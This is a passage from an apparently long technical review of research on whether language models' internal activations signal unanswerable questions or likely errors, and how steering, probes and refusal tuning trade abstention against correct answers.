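| SQuAD 2.0 | Gemma | 81.6% | 13.2% | 84.2 | 85.9 | 80.3 |
| RepLiQA | Llama | 96.1% | 3.3% | 96.4 | 98.1 | 68.1 |
| RepLiQA | Gemma | 90.7% | 12.6% | 89.0 | 98.0 | 62.3 |
| Natural Questions | Llama | 80.0% | 22.7% | 78.6 | 81.4 | 75.1 |
| Natural Questions | Gemma | 83.4% | 22.1% | 80.6 | 83.2 | 80.8 |
| MuSiQue | Llama | 77.8% | 23.5% | 77.1 | 83.0 | 69.6 |
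| MuSiQue | Gemma | 71.9% | 20.0% | 75.9 | 83.8 | 79.2 |

The direction's F1 ranged from 75.9 to 96.4. The classifier beat it in every row, by 0.9 to 9 points. The direction beat the instruction in six of the eight rows, and by a very wide margin on RepLiQA.

Much of the direction's lead over the instruction comes from a better cut-off. Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, and again leaving out RepLiQA, the rates imply AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.92 for the direction and 0.82 to 0.94 for the instruction. The two differ by no more than about 0.03 in any row. The model's own replies therefore ranked these questions about as well as the direction did, and the direction's practical advantage is that its cut-off can be adjusted.

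Some of the remaining errors come from the datasets. Lavi and colleagues examined 100 misclassified questions, half from SQuAD 2.0 and half from Natural Questions, and concluded that 26 were mislabelled. Eleven of these were Natural Questions items labelled unanswerable. The curators had swapped in a similar paragraph, which sometimes also contains an answer. For example, one question asks where the ileum is, and its passage describes the ileum as the last part of the small intestine. In another 12 cases, the passage contained the answer but did not clearly connect it to the question. The direction itself was at fault in 53 cases.

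If the sample is typical, wrong labels account for about 5 of the roughly 19 percentage points by which the direction falls short of perfect accuracy on these two datasets. But the researchers did not check the questions where the direction agreed with the label, and some of those labels must be wrong too.

### Transfer to other datasets

Developers rarely have labelled examples of the questions users will ask, so a detector is more useful if it works on data it wasn't built from. Slobodkin and colleagues had reported that a classifier trained on one dataset could classify questions from others. When Lavi and colleagues tested on new datasets, the share of unanswerable questions detected fell by an average of 30.2 percentage points for the classifier but only 7.4 points for the direction.

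These two numbers leave out the answerable questions, which makes the direction look better than it is. In Llama, the direction built from SQuAD 2.0 caught 97.9% of the unanswerable MuSiQue questions, but it also flagged 83.6% of the answerable ones as unanswerable. The direction built from MuSiQue caught only 18.5% of the unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 questions and flagged almost no answerable ones. The next table gives average F1 across both kinds of question, when the training and test questions come from the same dataset and when they come from different ones.

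| Model | Detector | Same dataset | Different dataset | Different dataset, cut-off reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Classifier | 86.5 | 65.9 | not reported |
| Llama | Direction | 83.7 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| Gemma | Classifier | 87.8 | 68.6 | not reported |
| Gemma | Direction | 82.4 | 72.6 | 79.2 |

With its original cut-off, the direction beat the classifier by only 3 or 4 points on unfamiliar data. Resetting the cut-off on 800 labelled questions from the new dataset, without changing the direction, produced the large gain. On Llama, the SQuAD 2.0 direction then caught 76.7% of the unanswerable MuSiQue questions and wrongly flagged 22.8% of the answerable ones. The direction still ranked the new questions well, and only the scale of its scores had changed.

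This is good evidence that the datasets share a signal, but weaker support for using it in a chatbot. Users ask a mixture of questions, and no single cut-off would suit them all. The comparison with the classifier is also uneven, because the researchers reset the cut-off only for the direction. The direction was significantly more accurate than the classifier in 14 of 24 transfers before the reset and in 21 after it.

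The classifier probably transfers badly because it fits a separate weight to each of several thousand activation values, and some of those weights capture quirks of one dataset. Other detectors also transfer unevenly. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, trained detectors for Gemma 2 on SQuAD 2.0, where linear probes reached an accuracy of about 0.9 and the best single SAE latents about 0.8. Both did well on equations with an undefined variable, but the probe did poorly at detecting whether the model knew a named person's age, and the latents did poorly on yes/no questions. Some latents did suit these other datasets, but a search on SQuAD 2.0 failed to find them. The probe could detect that a passage lacked the answer but not that a person was unfamiliar, which suggests that the model's signals for the two are at least partly separate.

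Lavi and colleagues also tried their directions on questions without passages. SelfAware contains questions that are subjective, philosophical or scientifically unsettled, and CREPE contains questions from online forums that rest on a false assumption. F1 was 71.3 to 78.7 on SelfAware and 59.1 to 61.9 on CREPE with the cut-offs reset, but at most 56.7 and 46.0 with the original cut-offs. Random guessing scores about 50 on a balanced test, so the directions are of very little use for detecting false assumptions.

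### Adding the direction

The researchers added the direction at its chosen layer and position, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$ between −2 and 2. They write in their introduction that the model "abstains in nearly all cases (96%)" at the highest strength, which includes answerable questions. Averaged over models and datasets, the steered models declined 96.8% of the unanswerable development questions and 95.2% of the answerable ones.

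With the instruction alone, the same models declined about 64% of unanswerable test questions and 14% of answerable ones. Steering added about 33 points on the unanswerable questions and 81 on the answerable ones, or 2.5 extra answerable questions declined for each extra unanswerable one. Declining everything would have given a ratio of 2.4. Under the bell-curve assumption, the AUROC would have stayed the same if steering had only shifted the threshold. The implied AUROC fell from about 0.85 to about 0.55, so the models also lost most of their ability to tell the questions apart when steered at this strength.

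When steered in the opposite direction, at a strength of −2, the models declined only 19.4% of unanswerable questions and 2.0% of answerable ones. They answered a few more of the answerable questions but also attempted four fifths of the unanswerable ones. For both models and all four datasets, abstention rose steeply on both kinds of question as the strength increased. These results are strong evidence that the direction affects whether a model declines, but they do not show that steering with it would make a model better at choosing which questions to decline.

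The published formula multiplies $\alpha$ by a direction of length 1, but the experiment probably multiplied $\alpha$ by the difference of averages at its original length. Gemma's cut-offs lie between about 14,000 and 40,000, and a vector of length 2 could hardly affect activations of that size.

### Why a good detector may steer badly

Some information that helps to detect a property is of little use for changing it. Suppose activations vary widely along one axis for reasons unrelated to answerability. A detector does better if it discounts that axis. A steering vector has to move the activations from where one group lies to where the other lies, even if that path runs partly along the noisy axis. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole family of directions between these two extremes:

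$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu.$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of averages, $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary within each group, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives less weight to the noisy axes. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction approaches the plain difference of averages. The researchers compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally, so that no direction could do better just because it was applied more strongly.

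In tests of truthfulness and sentiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, the best detectors reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of averages. But for truthfulness, steering with the best detector changed the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the difference of averages. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well.

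They then steered towards "unknown" on 4,000 questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions. The direction ran from questions that a model got right at least once in six attempts to questions it never got right, most of which it had declined. Steering with the detector worked almost as well as steering with the difference of averages in Qwen and Gemma, and less well in Llama. Adding the difference of averages turned 18% to 44% of uncertain errors, meaning wrong answers that the model seldom repeated when asked again, into abstentions, but only 2% to 5% of confident errors. On questions the models had answered correctly, abstention rose by 1 to 7 percentage points.

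In Gemma, this steering withheld about 70 wrong answers and 5 correct ones, a far better ratio than Lavi and colleagues achieved. It was much weaker than their steering and mostly turned answers that were already unstable into abstentions. Steering with a random direction had some of the same effect, raising abstention on uncertain errors by 1 to 9 points.

Sadeghi and Becker also combined the two uses by adding the direction only to questions that the detector flagged. They compared this with steering every question, matching the two methods on correct answers lost. In Llama, the combination withheld 29% of uncertain errors, compared with 25% for steering every question. The figures were 25% and 12% in Qwen, and 17% and 15% in Gemma. Reading the direction first therefore helped in all three models, but the gain was large only in Qwen.

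### Steering a model that answers questions about images

A question about a picture can also lack an answer, for example when it asks about an object that the picture doesn't show. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, steered SAE latents in LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B, an open model that takes images and text. Their method works in four steps:

1. They built 25,000 multiple-choice questions about images, each with "Unanswerable" among its four options. They made 20,000 of these unanswerable by showing the wrong image, asking about an absent object, adding a false assumption or removing the correct option.
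2. They kept only the questions that the model handled correctly, and looked for latents that were more active when it chose "Unanswerable" and latents that were more active when it answered.
3. They added the directions of the top three "abstain" latents and subtracted those of the top three "answer" latents, at every token of the prompt.
4. They multiplied this vector by a gate between 0 and 1, which rises with the activity of the "abstain" latents on the question at hand.

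This gate also reads the model's activations before adding the direction, and is meant to avoid steering answerable questions. One latent separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.998 on these constructed questions. But the second step kept only cases in which the model had abstained or answered correctly, so the latent may largely reflect whether the model was about to abstain or answer.

The baselines were the unsteered model, an instruction to abstain, and six methods that reject an answer after the model produces it, based on token probabilities, the model's own rating of the answer, or disagreement among samples. Two simpler interventions served as controls. "Logit bias" adds a constant to the model's score for the "Unanswerable" option, and "dense steering" adds a vector to the residual stream without using an autoencoder.

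The next table gives results on UNK-VQA, where researchers altered images or questions to make some questions unanswerable. The last column is the fall in accuracy on answerable questions divided by the rise in abstention on unanswerable ones. Declining at random would give 0.56.

| Method | Answerable: correct | Unanswerable: declined | Correct answers lost per unanswerable question caught |
|---|---|---|---|
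| No steering | 37.5% | 33.2% | n/a |
| Instruction to abstain | 6.1% | 93.8% | 0.52 |
| Best rejection method (model rates its own answer) | 30.4% | 48.5% | 0.46 |
| Dense steering | 33.1% | 45.2% | 0.37 |
| Dr. No, strength 3 | 33.4% | 44.8% | 0.35 |
| Dr. No, strength 5 (chosen setting) | 31.5% | 50.3% | 0.35 |
| Logit bias of 2 | 29.4% | 53.8% | 0.39 |
| Dr. No, strength 7 | 29.5% | 54.4% | 0.38 |

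At its chosen setting, Dr. No gained 17 points of abstention but lost 6 of the 37.5 points of correct answers. This is better than random declining and the rejection methods, but the controls achieved almost exactly the same result, dense steering at strength 3 and logit bias at strength 7. Logit bias only shifts a threshold, by adding a constant to one option's score, so on this test steering the latents did little that a threshold shift could not.

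Hasanov and colleagues compare their method with a logit bias of 1, which scores worse than a bias of 2. The task may also be too hard for the model to show much difference between methods. With four options, random guessing would be right 25% of the time, not far below the unsteered model's accuracy.

MM-UPD, the other image benchmark, pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable version and gives credit only if the model gets both right. On this measure, the benefit of steering depends on why the question has no answer.

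| Reason the question has no answer | No steering | Instruction | Best rejection method | Dr. No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option missing | 24.6 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 30.2 |
| Options don't fit the question | 37.2 | 50.5 | 49.4 | 45.5 |
| Question doesn't fit the image | 53.4 | 52.3 | 54.9 | 57.6 |

Steering reduced accuracy on the answerable versions by only about one point in each category. It beat the plain instruction only when the question did not fit the image, although Hasanov and colleagues describe it as better in all three categories. They suggest that the latents respond mainly to mismatches. When the correct option is missing, the image and question still match and point to a sensible answer, so the model has to check the list of options, and steering the latents helps little with that.

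The method worked better on written mathematics problems. The researchers found new latents in Qwen3.5-2B using solvable and unsolvable problems, and tested them on three mathematics sets from AbstentionBench. Steering raised abstention on unanswerable problems from 71.0% to 88.2%, but lowered accuracy on answerable ones from 71.3% to 69.2%. The best rejection method reached 84.9% abstention and 68.9% accuracy. On MuSiQue, where a model must combine several paragraphs to notice that a fact is missing, the unsteered model balanced answering and abstaining better.

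## Whether the internal signal tracks truth or recall

Steering can make a model decline selectively only if its activations differ between questions it will get wrong and questions it will get right. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* argues that activations mainly show whether the model is recalling something it learned about the subject. A model can recall something and still be wrong, so steering based on this signal would miss those errors.

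Earlier results had looked more promising. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) labelled a question known if all the model's sampled answers were right and unknown if all were wrong, and simple probes told the two groups apart accurately from the middle layers onwards. *Not One Belief* (2026) lists several other studies that trained classifiers to read truth from activations, though in one of them the classifiers transferred poorly between datasets. If the challenge is right, such probes may have done well because most of the errors in their data were of an easily detected kind.

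### Three kinds of answer

The researchers distinguish three kinds of answer:

- A *factual association* is a correct answer that draws on what the model learned about the subject, such as completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Honolulu".
- An *associated hallucination* is a wrong answer that also draws on what the model learned about the subject. The model may answer "Chicago" because Obama's name often appears near that city's in its training text.
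- An *unassociated hallucination* is a wrong answer with no such basis. A model that knows nothing about a woman called Brenda Johnston may still say that she was born in Portland.

To sort real answers this way, the researchers had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B each complete 12,293 sentences about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates. (The birthplace examples only illustrate the idea.) For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its prediction changed. They classed the error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. Mistral's counts were similar.

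### Why a wrong answer can look like a right one

The researchers disrupted each stage of factual recall in turn: gathering information at the subject's name, copying it to the last token of the prompt, and extracting the answer there. This changed the model's predictions about equally for correct answers and associated hallucinations, and much less for unassociated hallucinations. They acknowledge that the copying result is expected, since they used the same kind of intervention to label the errors. The results for the other two stages are more independent evidence.

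On this account, the model produces "Chicago" in the same way as "Honolulu". It gathers what it has learned about Obama, copies it forward and selects a strongly linked city. The internal process looks the same whether or not the city is linked to Obama in the way the question asked about.

The activations show the same pattern. In LLaMA's middle layers, the vectors at the subject's name were about 5% shorter for unassociated hallucinations than for correct answers, while those for associated hallucinations were about the same length. The researchers also measured how well each type of hallucination separates from correct answers at the last token, using a score that is 1 for perfectly distinct clusters and about 0 for overlapping ones. Unassociated hallucinations scored 0.40, and associated ones scored 0.00.

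Associated hallucinations are mostly about well-known people. The researchers divided the subjects LLaMA was asked about into three bands by Wikipedia page views. In the lowest band, 94% of answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. In the highest, 52% were correct, 34% were unassociated hallucinations and 14% were associated ones. Associated hallucinations were therefore about 1% of the errors in the lowest band and 29% in the highest.

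The researchers then tested how well various signals distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROCs for LLaMA.

| Signal | Unassociated hallucinations | Associated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |
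| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Mistral's last-token probe scored 0.92 and 0.63. The probability of the answer was no better than chance at detecting associated hallucinations, so the model gave these errors about as much probability as its correct answers. The labelling rule may partly explain this, because blocking attention to the name probably changes a confident prediction more than a vague one.

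The researchers' results show a weak internal signal for associated hallucinations, which contradicts their conclusion that these leave "no internal cues". The 95% confidence interval for LLaMA's last-token probe runs from 0.66 to 0.72, well above chance. At its middle cut-off, the probe caught 60% of associated hallucinations and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. Given LLaMA's mix of answers, using the probe at this cut-off to decide when to decline would lose about 1.3 correct answers for each associated hallucination avoided, compared with 2.5 for declining at random.

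Pooling the two kinds of error would hide this weakness, because LLaMA's unassociated hallucinations outnumbered its associated ones by five to one. A single probe that matched both last-token figures would have a combined AUROC of about 0.89. The researchers recommend reporting detection results separately for each kind.

### Refusal tuning on each kind of error

The researchers also fine-tuned the models to decline. They trained each model on 1,000 hallucinations of one kind, with refusals as the targets, and 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. They then tested each tuned model on 200 answers of each kind.

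LLaMA tuned on unassociated hallucinations declined 82% of new cases of that kind, but only 28% of associated hallucinations. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it could answer correctly, so it was no more likely to decline an associated hallucination than a correct answer.

After tuning on associated hallucinations, LLaMA declined only 33% of new cases of the same kind and 23.5% of unassociated hallucinations. The paper plots this model's over-abstention rate but does not state the number.

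If the first model's rates held across LLaMA's full set of answers, such tuning would avoid about 6,050 unassociated hallucinations and 390 associated ones, but lose about 1,030 correct answers. It would lose 0.17 correct answers for each unassociated hallucination avoided, compared with 0.47 for declining at random. Counting only associated hallucinations, it would lose 2.6 correct answers for each one avoided, slightly worse than the 2.5 for declining at random.

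The benefit would also be smaller for famous people. If the same rates held in the highest popularity band, the tuned model would lose about 0.5 correct answers per hallucination avoided, and associated hallucinations would make up 62% of the remaining errors. A signal of unfamiliarity can therefore catch many errors about obscure people but miss confident errors about famous people, whom users may be more likely to ask about.

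These results also suggest another explanation for why probes struggle near the boundary between known and unknown questions. An and colleagues attribute the overlap there largely to mislabelled examples and remove those questions before fine-tuning. Some of the overlap may instead consist of associated hallucinations, which have the right label but look like correct answers. Removing those questions would give cleaner training data, but the model would not be trained to decline them.

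Models sometimes make confident errors about facts they can recall. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) studies questions that a model repeatedly answers correctly, but answers wrongly and with high certainty when the prompt changes. A probe that detects whether the model knows the answer could be right about such a question and still fail to predict the error.

The evidence from refusal tuning is limited to one training method, two small models and short questions about people, with 200 test answers of each kind. The last-token probe could partly distinguish associated hallucinations from correct answers, so better training might have taught LLaMA to decline somewhat more of the questions that led to these hallucinations.

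### Evidence for more than familiarity

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested whether activations can reveal errors among a model's most confident answers, which they could not do if they showed only how familiar a subject is. It used FinQA, a set of questions about companies' financial reports, and kept only the answers that a model gave identically in all eight attempts. A probe that read the activations before the model began its answer separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.73.

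With Qwen3-8B, about 23% of these confident answers were wrong. Of the 5% that a probe ranked as most suspicious, 79% were wrong. Withholding that 5% would lose about 0.27 correct answers for each wrong one avoided, compared with 3.3 for withholding answers at random. When the probe flagged 30%, only 45% of the flagged answers were wrong, so the loss rose to about 1.2 correct answers for each wrong one avoided.

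The AUROC is close to the 0.69 that LLaMA's last-token probe reached on associated hallucinations, so the two papers' results agree more than their titles suggest. But the papers used different types of question. Answering a FinQA question usually requires finding figures in a report and calculating with them, so the probe may have detected difficult calculations. That would be useful, but it would not be evidence that the model can recognise a false memory.

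A probe can also predict errors by detecting that a question is hard for any model. To separate this from information specific to one model, *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model given the same question. Over full test sets, the other model's activations usually worked about as well. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, which could hide a difference between the two kinds of probe.

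They therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. For each of the three main models they tested, the model's own activations predicted its success on three factual datasets better than another model's activations did. They found no such advantage on mathematics. The factual advantage appeared about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the layers and grew with depth, as it would if it came from the model's own memory retrieval.

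This is good evidence that activations contain some information specific to the model, but the amount is small. The advantages reported for the best layers imply that probes on a model's own activations had AUROCs of only about 0.53 to 0.59 on these questions, compared with about 0.75 to 0.81 on the full factual test sets. Ashuach and colleagues also found that much of the probes' performance on factual questions remained when they reduced the questions to names and nouns. Both findings are compatible with a signal that tracks recall, since one model may remember a fact that another doesn't.

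Activations may contain more information about truth once the model has written its answer. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied probes that predict whether a finished answer is true, using 12 models and four datasets. Blocking information from the question's key words changed the probe's predictions for one group of answers but not for the other. For the second group, the predictions also barely changed when the model reread the answer without the question.

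When the probe's verdict depended on the question, the answer was more often correct and tended to involve a better-known subject. For obscure subjects, the probe relied more on the answer, so detecting errors about them doesn't always require a signal of unfamiliarity from the question. But a probe that uses the answer can only help after the model has produced it, which is too late to steer the model as it processes the question. For famous subjects, the probe relied on information flowing from the question, which in LLaMA was similar for correct answers and associated hallucinations.

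Alternatively, the model may judge its own knowledge in a separate step after recall. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether they could answer a question correctly and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They corrupted the subject's name, then restored the original activations one layer at a time to see which layers brought the judgement back. In Qwen2.5 models, the effect peaked about two thirds of the way through the layers, whereas earlier work had located factual associations about one third of the way through.

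A later step could in principle check what the model has recalled, but it doesn't seem to do so reliably. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on facts. All seven became more accurate, but the AUROC of their yes-or-no judgements fell in six. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 39% to 51%, while its AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.52. An accurate signal of truth or recall should have reflected the new knowledge, so these judgements are a poor measure of both.

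Other work supports the view that being familiar with an entity is distinct from answering correctly about it. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Even the smallest distinguished famous entities from invented ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.95. Yet it got all five answers right for none of 42 famous athletes, while the largest model did so for 19.

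Predicting which answers about famous athletes would be correct was much harder. A probe on the largest model achieved the best result, an AUROC of 0.93, but Brzezinka considers it only suggestive, and results varied widely between models and grading rules. In a later experiment, Brzezinka found that familiarity helped predict errors in Bielik-11B and Qwen3-14B even after accounting for the subject's popularity. Familiarity is therefore a useful but incomplete guide to whether an answer will be correct.

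### A test that would separate the two readings

The three-way division leaves out a fourth kind of answer, a correct one that draws little on what the model knows about the subject, such as a lucky guess. The researchers put all correct answers in one class, although some of these must have depended on the subject's name less than the average they used as a cut-off. Adding this fourth kind would give the two readings opposite predictions:

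| Kind of answer | If activations track truth, it resembles | If activations track recall, it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, but draws on knowledge of the subject | Other wrong answers | Correct answers from recall |
| Correct, but draws little on knowledge of the subject | Other correct answers | Unassociated hallucinations |

Lucky guesses are rare on questions with many possible answers, so the test would need many questions or multiple-choice options. It should also keep familiarity constant by comparing right and wrong answers about the same person. If a model gets Obama's university right but his birthplace wrong, his name cannot explain a difference in the activations. Researchers would have to train the probe on some types of fact and test it on others, so that it couldn't succeed by learning that birthplaces are harder than universities. A second probe on another model's activations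 would show how much of the signal reflects how hard the questions are for models in general.

The labels for confident errors should come from the model's behaviour, since labelling them by an internal intervention could build the result into the test. The rephrasing test of Kim and colleagues could supply these labels. It separates errors that some rewording corrects ("semantic illusions") from errors that persist ("confabulations"). The probe test could use wrong answers that stay the same across repeated attempts, and report the two groups separately. If the activations track only recall, a probe should score close to 0.5 on pairs matched for subject and confidence. A score well above 0.5 on new subjects and new types of fact would be evidence of a signal about truth.

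To test steering as well, researchers would add the probe's direction, or a difference of averages from the same pairs, to the model's activations and count how often the model declines the wrong answers and how often it declines the right ones. If the two rates rose together, the direction would not help the model avoid confident errors about famous subjects, even if the probe could detect those errors.

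## Why models answer despite an internal sign of unanswerability

Unanswerable questions produce a clearer signal in a model's activations than confident errors about famous people, which produce only a faint one. Lavi and colleagues could detect the signal of unanswerability even in models that went on to answer.

Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens between an internal sign that a question is unanswerable and the reply in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They see answers given despite this sign as a failure of control, in which the model has information that it should decline but something else determines how the reply begins.

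### The margin before the first word

Nguyen and colleagues split the tokens that could begin a reply into two sets. The abstention set $\mathcal{A}$ has 17 tokens that usually open an admission of ignorance, such as "Unfortunately", "Unknown" and "I" (as in "I don't know"). The commitment set $\mathcal{C}$ has all the others. The *commit-abstain margin* is the top score in the second set minus the top score in the first:

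$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t\in\mathcal{C}} z_t(x) - \max_{t\in\mathcal{A}} z_t(x),$$

where $z_t(x)$ is the score of token $t$ for question $x$. If "The" leads the answering tokens with a score of 18 and "Sorry" leads the abstaining ones with 16, the margin is +2 and the model starts to answer. With a negative margin, it starts to decline. The sign of the margin matched what the model did in its full reply 97.6% of the time. Most mismatches were replies that began with an answer and then turned back.

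The researchers took 1,000 questions, half of them unanswerable, from each of three datasets: SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and KUQ, whose unanswerable questions concern unsolved problems or future events. The measure described in the first section had an average AUROC of 0.811 on these questions but still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones. That share ranged from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B.

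The models also made the opposite error, declining answerable questions. On average across the paper's detailed results, the margin was negative for 29% of answerable questions. On MuSiQue, the models answered only 10% of unanswerable questions but declined 42% of answerable ones. Overall, the models did not lean towards answering. Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, error rates of 27% and 29% imply an AUROC of about 0.8 with the cut-off close to the middle, so most of the errors come from overlap between the two groups of questions.

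### Finding the parts that set the margin

Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads and an MLP, a block that processes the vector at each token separately. All of them add their outputs to the residual stream, so the margin is a sum of their contributions:

$$\Delta(x) = \kappa(x) + \sum_k v_k(x).$$

Here $v_k(x)$ is the contribution of head or MLP $k$, and $\kappa(x)$ contains a few remaining terms. A positive contribution pushes the model towards answering, and a negative one towards declining.

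The size of a contribution does not show whether the model depends on it, because the parts interact. Nguyen and colleagues therefore gave each of 72 to 87 promising parts per model a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the part's output. They left the model's weights alone and adjusted only the gates:

1. They tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
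2. Starting from that result, they continued tuning while also pushing every gate open.
3. Starting again from the first result, they continued tuning while pushing every gate shut.

If a part matters little, its gate moves the way it is pushed. Parts whose gates stayed open in the third step were labeled "commitment-promoting", and parts whose gates stayed shut in the second step were labeled "abstention-promoting". The procedure was repeated from ten random starting points, and only parts that received the same label at least eight times were kept.

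They call the remaining parts the *Commit-Abstain Circuit*. Depending on the model, it contains 2.0% to 11.8% of the heads and MLPs, with a median of 5.2%. In Gemma 3 12B it has only 16 parts. The sum of these parts' contributions alone had the same sign as the margin in 88% of cases.

The commitment-promoting parts tend to come before the abstention-promoting ones. In all ten models they outnumbered the abstention-promoting parts over the first 80% of the layers, by 1.8 to 1 on average, but the two counts were about equal by the last layer. Even on questions a model went on to decline, the running total favoured answering until about 80% of the way through the layers, then fell sharply. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the push to answer builds up first, and the correction comes late and is often too weak.

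The misleading names of the two roles weaken this explanation. The tuning opens a gate if the part's contribution is higher on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. A part that adds nothing on answerable questions and −2 on unanswerable ones, as an ideal abstention mechanism would, has a difference of +2, so the procedure would label it commitment-promoting. The paper's example of an abstention-promoting part adds 0.3 on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones, so it pushes towards answering on both, and more strongly on the questions the model should decline.

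The removal experiments fit this reading. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the commitment-promoting parts, 31.7% of held-out questions flipped from declining to answering and only 3.4% flipped the other way, a result they call counterintuitive. The margin's AUROC fell by an average of 0.17, compared with 0.07 when they removed the same number of random parts and 0.03 when they removed the abstention-promoting parts. The parts labelled as promoting answers therefore contribute substantially to recognising unanswerable questions. The experiments are good evidence that a small set of parts matters, but weaker evidence that an early push to answer competes with a late correction.

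### Amplifying the parts or reading them

Nguyen and colleagues used the circuit in two ways. First, they steered the model by multiplying the output of one group of parts. Second, they left the model unchanged and trained a small neural network classifier to predict from each part's contribution whether the question was answerable. The table gives averages over the ten models and three datasets, on held-out questions. The classifier's hallucination rate can be calculated from its accuracy and over-abstention.

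| Method | Hallucination rate | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own margin | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Abstention-promoting parts × 3 | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Commitment-promoting parts × 3 | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Classifier reading the circuit | 24.5% | 12.7% |

Amplifying the abstention-promoting parts reduced answers to unanswerable questions but increased refusals of answerable ones by nearly the same amount. The AUROC implied by the first three rows is nearly constant, at 0.76 to 0.77, so amplification shifted the threshold for declining without better separating answerable from unanswerable questions. A constant push toward abstention usually has this effect.

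Amplifying the abstention-promoting parts to 1,000 times their normal output did not help either, leaving the hallucination rate at about 26%, barely below where it started. Models rescale the residual stream before each part reads it, so an output amplified this much dominates the stream and only its direction matters. Amplifying the commitment-promoting parts this much almost eliminated over-abstention. Nguyen and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that the abstention signal alone cannot guarantee that a model declines. The contrast would also arise if some of the parts they call abstention-promoting push the model towards answering.

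The classifier gave better separation than the margin, with an AUROC of 0.864 on held-out questions, compared with 0.782, and an accuracy of 81.4%, compared with 69.2%. Most of the gain came from answering questions that the model would have declined. Over-abstention fell by almost four times as much as the hallucination rate.

Both the size of the gain and its direction depended on the dataset, as this table, calculated from the paper's detailed results, makes clear.

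| Dataset | Hallucination rate, margin → classifier | Over-abstention, margin → classifier |
|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 35% → 8% | 24% → 7% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 42% → 39% | 25% → 12% |
| MuSiQue | 12% → 26% | 47% → 19% |

On MuSiQue, the classifier more than doubled the hallucination rate. Its accuracy was 77%, but the margin's AUROC of 0.86 on all MuSiQue questions implies that the margin could have reached about the same accuracy with a better cut-off. Nguyen and colleagues fitted a cut-off for the classifier but left the margin's at zero, so part of the classifier's advantage comes from that choice. On KUQ, a better cut-off would have added almost nothing, so the gain from 71% to 92% accuracy must come from extra information in the separate contributions.

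A weighted sum of the contributions reached 79.8% accuracy, so the neural network added little. A network that read the same number of parts from outside the circuit reached only 69.4%, which supports the choice of parts. But HaMI, an existing detector that reads whole activation vectors, reached 79.2% without the circuit, so the information is available in several places and the circuit is one convenient way to read it.

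Applying the classifier to two datasets it had not trained on raised accuracy from 87% to 92% on HotpotQA and from 67% to 76% on SelfAware. The tests included two larger models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 35B. These results are better evidence of a general signal than the gain on KUQ.

### Two examples and a limit

The paper's two case studies show how hard it is to say when a model should have declined. In the first, Llama 3.2 3B was asked whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. It replied, "Yes, data sharing and patient engagement can improve MS monitoring." The margin was +7.94, and a single MLP in layer 19 contributed +8.27. The classifier also used the other contributions, and its output was to decline. KUQ labels the question unanswerable because it comes from open research, but the model's reply is not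 obviously a hallucination.

In the second, a passage described an election in which many of the Labour Party's key figures lost their seats in the Scottish Parliament. The question was "Many of whose key figures returned to parliament?" Ministral 3B replied that Labour's key figures did not return. The circuit's contributions added up to −5.22, but the full margin was +1.37, so the reply counts as an unsupported answer. A reader could equally take it as a correction of the question's false premise, which AbstentionBench would count as abstention. Some of the 27% of unanswerable questions that the models answered may also be corrections like this, since the margin depends only on the first word.

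Nguyen and colleagues state that they do not address wrong answers to answerable questions. Even KUQ contains questions that nobody can answer, not questions about facts that a particular model failed to learn. A model that names the wrong city as a famous person's birthplace may have no unanswerability signal for the circuit to read, so the findings cannot explain such errors.

### When a probe does much better than the model

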